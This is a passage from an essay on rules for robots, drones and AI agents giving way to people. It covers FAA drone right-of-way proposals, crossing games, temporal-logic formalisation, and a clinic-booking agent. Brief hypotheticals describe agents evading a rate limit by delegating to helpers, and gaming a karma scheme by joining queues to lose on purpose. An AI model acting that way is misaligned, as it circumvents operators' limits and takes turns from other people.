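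They would also have what the FAA calls presumptive right of way over aircraft with a pilot on board. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for public comment, lists four exceptions. The drone would have to give way if the crewed aircraft was:

1. broadcasting its location through ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends out an aircraft's position, altitude and speed at least once a second, or through an approved alternative device
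2. in Class B or Class C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
3. taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
4. over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five categories

Another part of the proposal would take some of this away. It would give drones the right of way within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, even over aircraft that broadcast their position, according to NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), a summary by the association of crop-dusting pilots. The proposal describes these "shielded areas" as places where no crewed aircraft are expected. Helicopter operators disagree, and their trade association reports in VAI's *Part 108* that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures.

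None of these rules depends on what the drone is carrying. Over open farmland, a drone carrying a burrito and a drone carrying blood for a transfusion would both have right of way over a crop duster that doesn't broadcast its position. Unlike Grush, the FAA is trying to solve the problem that a drone with nobody watching the sky around it can't easily avoid such an aircraft.

The agency considered making every pilot below 500 feet carry ADS-B Out, but decided it would cost pilots too much. Instead, it plans to set requirements for a cheap portable beacon that pilots could use "solely to retain right-of-way" over these drones, a phrase quoted in AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. Pilots could then decide whether priority was worth the price. A pilot who carried the beacon only for this purpose could switch it off, but would lose the right of way until it was on again.

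The FAA chose Class B and C airspace because it considers collisions more likely there. Drones would also have to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but only in those areas and over Category 5 areas. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Pearl and Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, point out that population density is a poor guide to the risk of a collision in the air. It shows how many people a falling drone might hit, but a thinly populated valley can have many crop dusters flying in it.

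### What the pilots object to

The FAA says it received roughly 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. AOPA (2025), the main association of American aircraft owners and pilots, objects above all to changing the decades-old principle that the less manoeuvrable aircraft generally has the right of way. An aeroplane, for example, avoids a balloon. Many drones can stop in mid-air or turn abruptly, so they are among the aircraft best able to get out of the way.

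At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system, so they can't use ADS-B Out. The portable beacon is meant for them, but nobody sells one yet. GAO reports that the FAA wrote standards for an earlier beacon of this kind, but no manufacturer produced it, partly because of development costs. A government test of newer prototypes found that the signal weakens depending on where in the cockpit the pilot mounts the beacon, which way it points and how the aircraft is built, and that these losses can multiply.

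Some drones might still fail to detect a pilot with a working beacon. AOPA points out that the beacons would transmit only to nearby aircraft, not to ground stations, while the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. A drone that got its traffic information from the ground would fly as if the pilot had no beacon. AOPA therefore wants the FAA to require onboard receivers, which seems necessary whatever else the agency decides.

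Recreational pilots also object to paying. In *Drone Regulations* (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association argues that pilots who buy beacons would be helping to fund a lucrative business that isn't theirs. It adds that a balloon may be unable to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning. The law treats ultralights as vehicles and already requires them to avoid all aircraft, including drones, so the proposal would give them a way to gain priority if their pilots could find a light enough beacon.

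Drone companies disagree about whether all drones under Part 108 should have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that Amazon's delivery service supports the requirement, partly because the same sensors help drones avoid birds and kites. Its competitor Wing opposes it because of the added weight and complexity. Amazon already flies with detection equipment, so the requirement would cost it less than companies that don't, but its argument may still be right.

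The rule isn't final, and the published version may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the contents were not yet public. The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Ambrose thought that if the FAA followed the latest comments, it would probably confirm that crewed aircraft keep the right of way in at least some low-altitude airspace.

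### Priority only for people whom machines can detect

Outside the listed places, the proposal would let people keep priority over a machine only if the machine can detect them. One reason to accept this is that a drone can't give way to an aircraft it can't detect. A law that orders it to yield anyway gives the pilot a legal right but doesn't protect them. Even AOPA agrees that drones can avoid only what they can detect, though it concludes that drone companies should buy better sensors.

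Making the pilot detectable may also be much cheaper. Suppose a beacon costs $500 and a good set of sensors for a drone costs $2,000. Equipping the 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems would cost $8.5 million, and equipping 50,000 drones would cost $100 million. Pilots could also use beacons to avoid one another, and balloonists and glider pilots have asked for such devices for years. People in the industry told GAO that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, that microphones pick up wind and traffic, and that the added weight of sensors makes a drone do more damage in a collision.

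But the pilots don't have to pay for the cheapest solution. In this example, drone companies could buy each of those pilots a beacon and still save more than $90 million. AOPA has suggested that the FAA explore a subsidy, like the rebate the FAA once offered for ADS-B Out. A subsidy would largely resolve the pilots' complaint about cost, but not their complaint about safety.

That complaint is harder to answer, because the proposal requires the party that is worse at spotting the other to yield. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, which estimated that pilots near airports would see small hobby drones well under 10% of the time. Pilots can't rely on electronics either, because federal rules generally bar drones from using ADS-B Out to keep their signals from overloading the frequencies other aircraft need. Large Part 108 drones would be easier to see, but many delivery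 drones would still be small.

Suppose that in 100 dangerous encounters, a pilot would spot the drone in 10, and a camera on the drone would spot the pilot's silent aircraft in 80. If only the pilot is responsible for avoiding a crash, the pilot will miss the drone in 90 encounters. If only the drone is responsible, it will miss the aircraft in 20. If both are responsible and their failures are unrelated, neither will spot the other in 18. Requiring the drone to look out therefore makes far more difference than requiring the pilot to, provided that the camera works about this well.

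Sensors on drones do fail. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, although Amazon had advertised their ability to detect and avoid obstacles. AOPA reported that Amazon said its own review had found nothing wrong with the drones or their technology, and that it began checking delivery areas for cranes more carefully. Mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft have been rare. Federal investigators told GAO that they had investigated 37 drone incidents since 2006 and attributed five to such collisions. But most drones in those years had to stay within sight and give way to everyone, so we can infer little from the figure about what would happen under Part 108.

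Some aircraft have good reasons not to broadcast their position. The FAA lets police and military aircraft turn off their transmitters on certain missions, and Congress bars it from requiring ADS-B Out on some military aircraft. When an advisory committee recommended a similar change to the right of way in 2022, the FAA told GAO that the recommendation didn't account for these aircraft or for other low-flying aircraft without the equipment. The exceptions in the FAA's proposal only partly address this, because a police helicopter on a covert mission over farmland would still have to avoid the drones.

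The EAA would separate right of way from the duty to avoid a crash. It holds that every pilot must look out for other aircraft and avoid them, whoever has the right of way, and that drones should have the same duty everywhere. A pilot without a beacon might then have to change course for a drone she sees, but the drone would also have to avoid her if she didn't see it. Pearl and Badgi similarly recommend requiring drones to detect other aircraft on their own wherever they are likely to meet ones that don't broadcast, along with a long-term effort to get more aircraft broadcasting.

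Another possibility is to keep drones and crewed aircraft apart. ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021) proposes airspace that can be reserved for aircraft without ADS-B. A balloon club could book a valley for Saturday morning, for example, and drones would stay out. Reservations suit flights planned in advance better than crop dusting or emergency helicopter flights. The EAA has also long opposed dividing up the airspace, because pilots could lose access to part of it.

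The same principle would be much harder to defend on a sidewalk. If a city let delivery robots go first unless a pedestrian's phone signalled that she was there, children, people with a flat battery and people who can't afford a phone would all have to step aside. The robot also needs such a signal much less than the drone does, since it moves slowly and can detect a person a few metres away with an ordinary camera. A rule that people must make themselves detectable is reasonable only where machines can't be expected to detect them unaided and anyone who needs a device can get one. The second condition isn't yet met in the air either, because the beacons aren't on sale.

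### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

Machines that detect people perfectly have a different problem, because people who know that a machine will always stop have no reason to wait for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a street crossing as a game of chicken, in which a pedestrian chooses whether to cross or wait and an approaching car either stops or drives on. The table uses made-up numbers to show how bad each outcome is for each side.

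| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian −10,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1, car 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. Both are stable because neither side would do better by changing its action alone. Which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

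Let p be the chance that the car won't stop. The pedestrian loses 10,000p on average by crossing and 1 by waiting, so crossing is worthwhile only if p is below 1 in 10,000. A human driver may be looking at a phone, and a pedestrian who thinks even one driver in a thousand is doing so will wait. If an automated car is certain to stop, p is zero, so the pedestrian should always cross, and the car then loses 1 every time.

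On a quiet street this hardly matters. Suppose a car can go only when no pedestrian will arrive for the next T seconds, and pedestrians arrive independently at a rate of λ a second. The average wait for such a gap is

W = (e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

If the car needs a six-second gap and one person arrives every ten seconds on average, the car waits about two seconds. The wait rises to 32 seconds with one person every two seconds, and to more than six and a half minutes with one every second. Ten times as many pedestrians make the car wait about 180 times as long, so a rule that works well in a suburb can stop traffic in a city centre.

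Millard-Ball sees some good in this result. If pedestrians can cross wherever they like, cities may become better places to walk, though automated cars may spread more slowly because they are so easy to hold up. The people in those cars have claims too, and unlike a delivery robot's customer, they are in the vehicle being delayed. A bus with 40 passengers that stops for one pedestrian at a time can waste far more time than it saves. A traffic light deals with this by giving each side a turn, much as guaranteeing a robot a share of elevator rides does.

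The model also leaves out things that should make pedestrians careful. A car at 30 miles an hour needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it reacts instantly. And while people still drive some cars, a pedestrian who mistakes one of them for an automated car may be killed.

### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Many people let others go first out of courtesy, although the crossing game assumes that they take whatever they can get. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus and colleagues tested whether people extend the same courtesy to machines. They ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI system. Four of the five games were standard ones, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by letting a cooperative partner down. The fifth was a new game about returning a favour.

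Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, yet they cooperated with it less. They took advantage of an AI they expected to treat them well, so distrust can't explain their behavior. The result fits the pedestrian who steps out because the car will stop, and it suggests that a robot can't count on earning goodwill by yielding.

This isn't true everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), by Karpus and colleagues, compares people in Japan and the United States in the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while the Japanese participants treated the two much alike. A robot that always gives way might therefore get stuck in New York but not in Tokyo.

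Both studies used games played for small stakes with a partner whom participants never met, whereas a person in a hallway has to look at the robot, and perhaps at the neighbours. In the online elevator experiment, at least half of the people in every group were willing to let a robot go first after it asked. People may exploit a machine more readily when nobody explains the purpose of its errand.

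### Making robotaxis more assertive

Companies that run automated cars have a reason to make them yield less. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had made its cars drive more assertively. A Waymo product manager said the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, where the streets are busy.

Assertive driving helps most where the rules leave it unclear who should go. When four cars arrive at a junction together, a car that waits for everyone else may wait a long time. If it starts to roll forward, it shows the others that it intends to take its turn, and nobody loses anything they had a right to. Rolling forward helps much less with a pedestrian who knows that the car will stop in the end, because it is then a bluff. The bluff can work only if people aren't quite sure the car will stop, and a company shouldn't create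 that doubt by making its cars slightly dangerous.

Assertive driving also affects people unequally. A confident young man may bet that the car will stop and cross anyway, while an older woman with a walking stick waits on the curb. If assertive cars mostly delay the people who are easiest to frighten, they defeat much of the purpose of a duty to yield. A company could reduce this effect by limiting assertive driving to encounters with other vehicles.

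### The robot that freezes in a crowd

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is trying to take advantage of it. Trautman and Krause described this in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A cautious robot predicts where each person nearby will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, so it keeps clear of a wider area around each person. In a dense enough crowd, these areas overlap and leave no safe path, so the robot stops.

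Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would go in its absence might find no gap in a crowd. People get through because they make room for one another. Someone walking towards a group expects one of them to turn a shoulder, and that person expects the same in return. Trautman and Krause therefore had their robot predict how people would respond to its movements, so that it could start down a path that would open once people adjusted.

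They and two colleagues later tested this idea in a crowded university cafeteria, over 488 runs. The robot that allowed for cooperation did about as well as one that a person steered by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Yielding to everyone made that robot slower and less safe, probably because people find it hard to walk around a robot that keeps stopping and changing its path.

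A robot that freezes to yield to people defeats the purpose of yielding, because it stands in the middle of the corridor while they squeeze past on both sides. It would take up less of their space if it moved forward slowly and let them adjust. But this relies on people giving way a little, and some can't, such as a blind man who doesn't see the robot or a woman pushing a loaded cart. So the robot must still be able to stop when people don't make room.

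### Conditions for an exemption

A robot needs an exemption when it makes people stop and wait for it, but not for ordinary cooperation of this kind, in which each side gives up a step or two. Grush asks, but doesn't answer, what would prevent a logistics company from programming its robots to exaggerate their priority, and how a traffic authority could verify that a robot really carries medical supplies. An exemption should require at least a verifiable need, a visible signal, a limit, and a penalty for false claims.

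Someone other than the delivery company should be able to confirm the need. A hospital could do this, since it gains nothing from speeding up ordinary food deliveries. It could issue a code for each emergency delivery, and the robot would have priority only while that code was valid. Payment shouldn't count as a need. Grush worries about a two-tier system in which wealthy customers buy their way through crowds.

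People nearby also need to know that the robot is on an urgent errand. Grush thinks that sirens on delivery robots would make a neighbourhood unbearable, and suggests distinctive colours or symbols, or a soft chirp like the sound at a pedestrian crossing. A sound matters for blind pedestrians, who can't see colours or symbols and could block the robot without knowing it was urgent. The signal has to be rare to be useful. Suppose one delivery in 100 is truly urgent, and companies falsely mark one in ten of the others. Fewer than one in ten of the robots showing the signal would then be on an urgent errand. Passers-by would learn to ignore the signal, and it would no longer help the cardiac patient.

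Limits should apply to both how the robot behaves and how long its priority lasts. It could go ahead of people at a doorway or an elevator, but not exceed the usual speed limit or pass closer to people than other robots may. Its priority should end when it hands over the medicine, so that it yields to everyone on the way back. It should also give way to anyone having an emergency of their own, so it has to stop and let people object. Under the proposed drone rule, a drone loses its presumptive right of way near airports and over the densest areas, but elsewhere it has priority for the whole flight, regardless of need.

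A fine deters false claims only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being checked is more than the company gains by lying. Suppose that skipping the queue is worth $2 per delivery and inspectors check one claim in 200. The fine then has to be more than $400. Suspending a company's exemption after repeated false claims might deter it more, but would also delay its genuine emergencies, so the hospital would need another carrier ready. An honest mistake shouldn't count as a false claim. A robot is right to hurry with a drug that a doctor ordered urgently, even if the patient turns out not to need it.

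These checks are for machines whose principals are absent. The passenger in an automated wheelchair and the blind woman with her guide robot are plainly visible, and neither should have to carry a certificate or answer a stranger's questions about a disability. Someone might occasionally walk beside a delivery robot and pretend it was a guide, but that would delay other people by a few seconds, a much smaller burden than making disabled people prove their disability at every door.

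## Writing a rule for giving way

Florida law requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians, but a programmer has to settle much more before a robot can follow it. The programmer has to decide, for example, whether a woman still looking for her keys by the mailboxes is waiting for the elevator and, if she is, whether standing still in front of the doors counts as yielding. Writing a usable rule means answering seven questions.

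1. What is the resource? For the robot at the elevator, it could be one ride in one car.
2. Who counts as a human claimant, and how does the agent recognise one? The robot might count anyone within two metres of the doors.
3. When does contention begin? If it begins only when the doors open, the robot can ignore a resident who is ten steps away.
4. What does yielding require? The robot might have to back away, or only to stay out of the car.
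5. How long may the rule hold the agent back?
6. Who is exempt, and who confirms it?
7. What does the agent record? If nobody knows when the resident arrived and when the robot boarded, nobody can settle a complaint.

Any definition of who is waiting for the lift favours somebody. If the robot counts everyone within two metres, it will wait for a man who is only meeting a friend, but if it counts only people who have pressed the button, it will miss a man who can't press it because he is carrying a box. Missing him is usually the worse mistake, so the wider definition suits a quiet lobby, though in a crowded one it could keep the robot downstairs all morning.

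### The rule in symbols

Engineers have had to make traffic law this precise for automated cars, and many use temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses a common version with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | not, and, or |
| A → B | if A, then B |
| □A | A is always true from now on |
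| ◇A | A is true now or at some later time |
| ○A | A is true at the next moment |
| A U B | A stays true until B becomes true, and B does become true |

Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers at a junction to give way to people who have started to cross. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) writes it as

□(watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC))

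One rule for automated vehicles at junctions is that a vehicle must always give way if it is watching another road user and that road user is crossing. As written, a car that never watches for anyone can't break this rule, because the condition is never met. A rule for AI agents should instead depend on whether a person is there, and should separately require the agent to look.

The formula also leaves "give way" undefined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* separates putting a rule into logical form from defining its terms so that a machine can evaluate them. Most of the seven questions are about definitions. Even "at the same time" needs one. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) gives each vehicle a waiting time, and two vehicles arrive at the same time if both waiting times are zero.

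The duty to yield needs four statements, each true or false at any moment:

- C: a particular person and the agent both want the resource
- E: the agent is exempt
- G: the agent takes the resource
- D: the person gets the resource or leaves

The rule is then

□((C ∧ ¬E) → (¬G W D))

Whenever a person and a non-exempt agent contend for a resource, the agent doesn't take it until the person gets it or leaves. W means "weak until" and is short for (¬G U D) ∨ □¬G. An ordinary "until" would also require the person to get the resource or leave eventually, which the agent can't ensure. The rule covers each person separately, so if three people are waiting, the agent waits for all three. G means that the agent starts using the resource, so a robot already riding an elevator doesn't have to get out. The exemption is in the "if" part, where *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* also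 puts exceptions.

Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, whether or not anyone could get hurt. A progress property requires something good to happen. If R means that the agent requests the resource, the progress part is

□(R → ◇≤T G)

A rule for giving way can require that every request succeed within a time T. Without this limit, an agent could wait ten years and the rule would still not be broken, because the request might succeed later. Metric temporal logic can express such time limits, and researchers have used it to formalise parts of the German traffic code, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

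### When people keep arriving

The two parts can contradict each other. Suppose T is ten minutes and the robot requests the elevator at 8:30. Ann waits from 8:29 to 8:33, Bo from 8:31 to 8:37 and Cy from 8:36 to 8:41. Someone is waiting at every moment until 8:41, so the safety part keeps the robot out until then, but the progress part requires it to board by 8:40.

The chance of this rises steeply as a building gets busier. If people arrive at random at a rate of λ a second and each waits w seconds, the average unbroken stretch with somebody waiting lasts

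(e^(λw) − 1) / λ

If each person waits a minute, the stretch lasts about three minutes when someone arrives every 30 seconds on average, and more than 13 minutes when someone arrives every 15 seconds. Designers can look for such contradictions before they build anything. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal models of several traffic rules to find any that may conflict.

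When two rules can conflict, designers have to decide which matters more. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function r that scores how badly every possible outcome x violates it, with r(x) = 0 meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the highest rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second.

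Suppose everyone the robot goes ahead of waits one more minute:

| Robot boards at | Time past the ten-minute limit | Total delay to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | 0 | 2 minutes (Ann and Bo) |
| 8:39 | 0 | 1 minute (Cy) |
| 8:41 | 1 minute | 0 |

The robot boards at 8:41 if yielding ranks higher, and at 8:39 if the time limit does. In the second case, it could also meet the limit by boarding at 8:32, but waiting until 8:39 delays fewer people. A real robot can't know at 8:32 who will be waiting at 8:39, so a simpler version would yield to everyone for almost ten minutes and then take the next ride.

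The table measures how much delay the robot causes, not just whether it causes any. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with a speed limit of 45 kilometres an hour. If the penalty is 1 for any speeding, then once the car has had to exceed the limit, slowing down again doesn't reduce the penalty. They suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead. Similarly, under a yes-or-no rule about yielding, once the robot had to delay someone, delaying twenty people would count the same as delaying one.

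Unlike the method of Kampik and colleagues, ranking the rules doesn't require a shared scale for comparing the two sides' losses. But a higher rule always overrides a lower one, however small the benefit. If yielding ranked highest, the robot would wait all day to save one resident a second. The time limit should therefore usually rank above yielding, and avoiding injury above both. The limit can be generous, since the robot goes ahead of people only when the time runs out.

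Censi and colleagues prove that adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already expresses. A city could therefore write the main rules and let each building add its own below them, such as one about where a robot should wait. The city would have to write exemptions, such as one for medicine, into the main rules, because the duty to yield would override any exemption ranked below it.

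A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which gives designers more freedom. That may be harmless for one company's cars. But if two delivery companies in the same building ranked yielding and the time limit in opposite orders, residents wouldn't know what to expect from a robot.

### Guarantees that depend on everyone

Machines that all follow the same rules can do better. In *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020), simulated cars share a grid of roads. A car ahead has precedence over one behind, and every car keeps enough room to brake to a stop. If two cars want to make conflicting moves, they decide which has priority by comparing token counts, which each car can read from its neighbours. Cai and colleagues prove that this protocol prevents collisions in all traffic. Their proof that every car makes progress covers only sparse traffic, even though every car obeys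 the protocol.

*Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (Marino, Fagiolini and Pallottino, 2011) uses waiting time to decide which factory vehicle goes first through a door or one-lane corridor. At first, the vehicle with the higher fixed priority goes through. The vehicle that has to wait starts a timer, and as long as any timer is running, the vehicle that has waited longest goes next. A vehicle already inside has top priority until it leaves, so no other vehicle can force it out.

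This would give a robot in a lobby too much priority. After letting one resident go first, the robot would go ahead of everyone who arrived later. The ten-minute limit delays this advantage, so most residents would never notice it.

Neither protocol includes people, who don't publish their token counts or timers. When the robot's ten minutes are up, a resident may still walk into the elevator ahead of it, and the robot has to let her because avoiding injury ranks highest. The progress part lets the robot go first but can't make people wait. A web server can guarantee each request a turn because it decides which request to handle next.

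### Three places to put the rule

Designers can train an AI model to yield, build the rule into the software that runs the model, or have the resource enforce it.

| Place | What it can detect | How it can fail | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | The task, and the page or scene in front of the agent | The model treats similar cases differently, or its user talks it out of yielding | The model's developer, and partly the operator and user |
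| The software around the model | Every request that passes through it from the operator's agents | The agent uses a tool the software doesn't cover, or the operator switches the rule off | The operator |
| The resource | All requests and the current load | It mistakes people for agents, or can't tell that an errand is urgent | The resource's owner |

The rule has to be applied by a system that can detect when it applies. On a website, only the server receives both the person's request and the agent's, so the server should normally decide the order. An agent's operator could make it pause before every request, but the agent would then pause even when nobody else was using the site, and it still couldn't detect whether it had let anyone go first. A sidewalk has no server, so a robot has to detect people itself, and the company that programs it gains from a narrow definition of whom it must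 give way to.

The software around the model is the best place to enforce any limit it can count. If the software allows one request a minute, the user can't argue the limit away, and the model doesn't have to remember it after hours of work. The software can also count the requests of 40 agents together, even when no single agent knows what the other 39 are doing. The trained model is more useful for cases nobody anticipated, such as a handwritten note that reserves the elevator until noon for a family moving out.

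### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The two companies publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others". Losing a place in a queue is rarely a serious harm, so this goal gives an agent little reason to wait.

The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec offers more guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, consider the circumstances of the people affected, and follow relevant social norms. A patient who loses an appointment to an agent is affected, and waiting one's turn is a social norm, so an agent that follows these principles has a reason not to push into a queue it can see.

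Its user may be able to tell it to do so anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, the highest in its ranking of instructions, to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but concedes that users may already have been able to do this in practice. A company that builds a booking service on OpenAI's model can add its own rule about waiting, and users can direct the model only within the limits the company sets.

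Mowshowitz describes two other additions that apply to queues. A model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent limited to one request a minute shouldn't start ten helpers that send one each. The model should also treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. An agent that suspects a clinic's website is a simulation still shouldn't fill the calendar with bookings it doesn't need.

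Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the constitution distinguishes three kinds of principals whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, operators who build on Claude, and users. A stranger in the same queue is none of these and so can't order Claude to wait, though Claude may still have reason to consider their interests. According to the legal analysis site Lawfare, the constitution sets high-level values that override other instructions but doesn't dictate precisely what to do in a given situation.

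Such general principles leave most of the seven questions open. An agent that wants to consider the people it affects still has to decide whether they include rivals it can't see, how long to wait for them, how much of a shared resource it may take, and how to weigh a stranger's interests against its own user's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Queues need a more uniform standard, because if one agent decides that ten seconds is a decent wait and another decides on ten minutes, the more considerate agent's user always loses.

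Developers also have little independent guidance on writing these documents, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. A written principle doesn't guarantee the behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

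### Credit for giving way

A party that yields today could also earn priority for later. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme of this kind for cars at intersections. Each car has a balance of karma points. When two cars meet, each bids some of its points. The higher bidder goes first and gives the points it bid to the other car. A coin toss settles ties. No car can hold more than a fixed maximum, so the winner gives fewer points if the full bid would push the other car above it.

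Suppose a robot with 8 points and a resident with 5 use this scheme at an elevator. On Monday the robot has an ordinary parcel and bids 0. The resident is late for work and bids 2, so she goes first and gives the robot 2 points, which leaves it with 10 and her with 3. On Tuesday the robot has medicine and bids 6 against her 1. It goes first and gives her 6 points, which leaves it with 4 and her with 9. Nobody has had to check whether the medicine was urgent, because a robot that bids high for an ordinary parcel has fewer points left for the next real emergency.

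Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods. At each meeting, a car had an even chance of being in a hurry. The penalty for waiting was 3 for a car in a hurry and zero for any other. If a coin toss decides who goes first, the average penalty for the car that waits is 1.5. If a car in a hurry always goes ahead of one that isn't, the average falls to 0.75. Self-interested cars came very close to this second result when they gave enough weight to future meetings, and they shared the delays about as evenly. Cars that gave the future no weight bid everything whenever they were in a hurry and did much worse, though still better than with a coin toss.

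These results assume that all cars meet equally often and are in a hurry equally often. People and agents differ in both ways. An agent could join thousands of queues for things it doesn't want, lose on purpose and collect points each time. The total number of points is fixed, so those points would come from other people's balances. The simulation capped each car at 12 points, but someone with 50 agents could hold 600 unless the agents shared one account. People would also have to keep bidding, which would be difficult while carrying shopping.

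A shared scheme would work better if people didn't have to take part. People would go first without bidding, and an agent that yielded to one would earn a point it could use only to go ahead of other agents. A robot that had let six residents go ahead would then board before a robot that had just arrived. The points should belong to the principal and expire after a while. A robot should earn points only when it has a delivery to make, or companies would send empty robots to lobbies to collect them. The points would share delays more fairly among the agents, but no robot would get upstairs while people kept arriving, so the rule would still need a time limit.

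### An agent that books medical appointments

Suppose Leila asks an agent to book a routine skin check. Her clinic posts cancelled appointments on its website at irregular times, and whoever submits the form first gets the slot. Some patients check the site themselves, others phone, and some may have agents. The site sometimes shows that a receptionist is holding a slot for a caller, but it doesn't otherwise show who else is looking.

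If the clinic had a waiting list or held a draw, the agent should enter once in Leila's name and let the clinic decide the order. Without either, it could follow this specification:

| Part of the rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Resource | Seeks one routine appointment for Leila |
| Human claimants | Counts anyone booking for themselves online, by phone or at the desk, and treats unidentified rivals as possible people |
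| Start of contention | Treats a slot as contested from the moment it appears |
| Yielding | Leaves a slot alone while the clinic holds it for a person. Otherwise checks at random times, every two hours on average, and books the first suitable slot it finds |
| Time limit | Reports to Leila after seven days if it has found nothing |
| Exemption | Seeks an earlier slot only if the clinic's staff confirm that Leila needs one, and tells her to phone them if her symptoms change |
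| Record | Keeps the time of each check, the slots it saw, and why it took or left each one, but no details about other patients |

The clinic's own rules rank highest, followed by yielding, the time limit and, last, getting the earliest possible date. The time limit differs from the robot's. If B means that the agent has booked an appointment and I that it has informed Leila of its failure, the progress part is

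□(R → ◇≤7 days (B ∨ I))

The agent can message Leila however many patients are looking, so messaging her never conflicts with giving way. She can then phone the clinic, try another one or let the agent continue. Only the clinic could promise an appointment within seven days, and only if it had enough slots. If it reserved five slots a week for agents and 40 agents were waiting, the last would wait eight weeks.

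The random checks are for when the agent can't tell whether its rivals are people. Suppose six other patients each check the site at random times, every two hours on average. An agent that checked every few seconds would take almost every slot, but if it checks as often as the patients do, it has the same chance of getting a slot as each of them, one in seven. The chances would also be equal with two rivals or twenty, so the agent doesn't need to know how many rivals it has or what they are.

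Watching constantly and waiting a fixed time before booking would work less well. With six rivals, a wait of 39 minutes would also give Leila a one-in-seven chance. With two rivals, the same wait would give her about a one-in-two chance, which is more than her share, and with twenty she would almost never get a slot.

This gives Leila an equal turn, so it doesn't put people first. That seems fair here, because each rival probably represents one patient who needs an appointment about as much as she does, whether or not that patient uses software to look. To give an advantage to people who spend their own time checking, the agent could check half as often, which would cut Leila's chance at each slot to one in 13. At the equal pace, with one new slot a day and always six rivals, about a third of users like her would get the message after a week instead of a booking.

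Leila's agent can't protect anyone from another patient's agent that checks every second. Speeding up would give Leila a better chance but wouldn't help the patients who check by hand. So the agent keeps checking at the same pace and tells Leila after a week that it has hardly seen a free slot. Its restraint leaves her with a worse chance of getting an appointment until the clinic introduces a draw or a waiting list.

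The booking company should use the software around the model to time the checks and keep the record. Then the agent can't check faster, even if Leila tells it to. The model reads the page and handles surprises, such as a notice that Wednesday's slots are for children. The clinic's system limits each patient to one booking.

Suppose Leila makes her request on Monday morning. On Tuesday at 11:10 the agent finds a slot for Thursday, but a receptionist is holding it for a caller, so the agent records the hold and doesn't book the slot. On Wednesday at 3:20 it finds a slot for Friday, sees no sign that anyone else wants it, and books it. The agent then stops checking, even though an earlier slot might open up, because Leila has an appointment and other patients are still looking for one.

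## Checking whether agents give way

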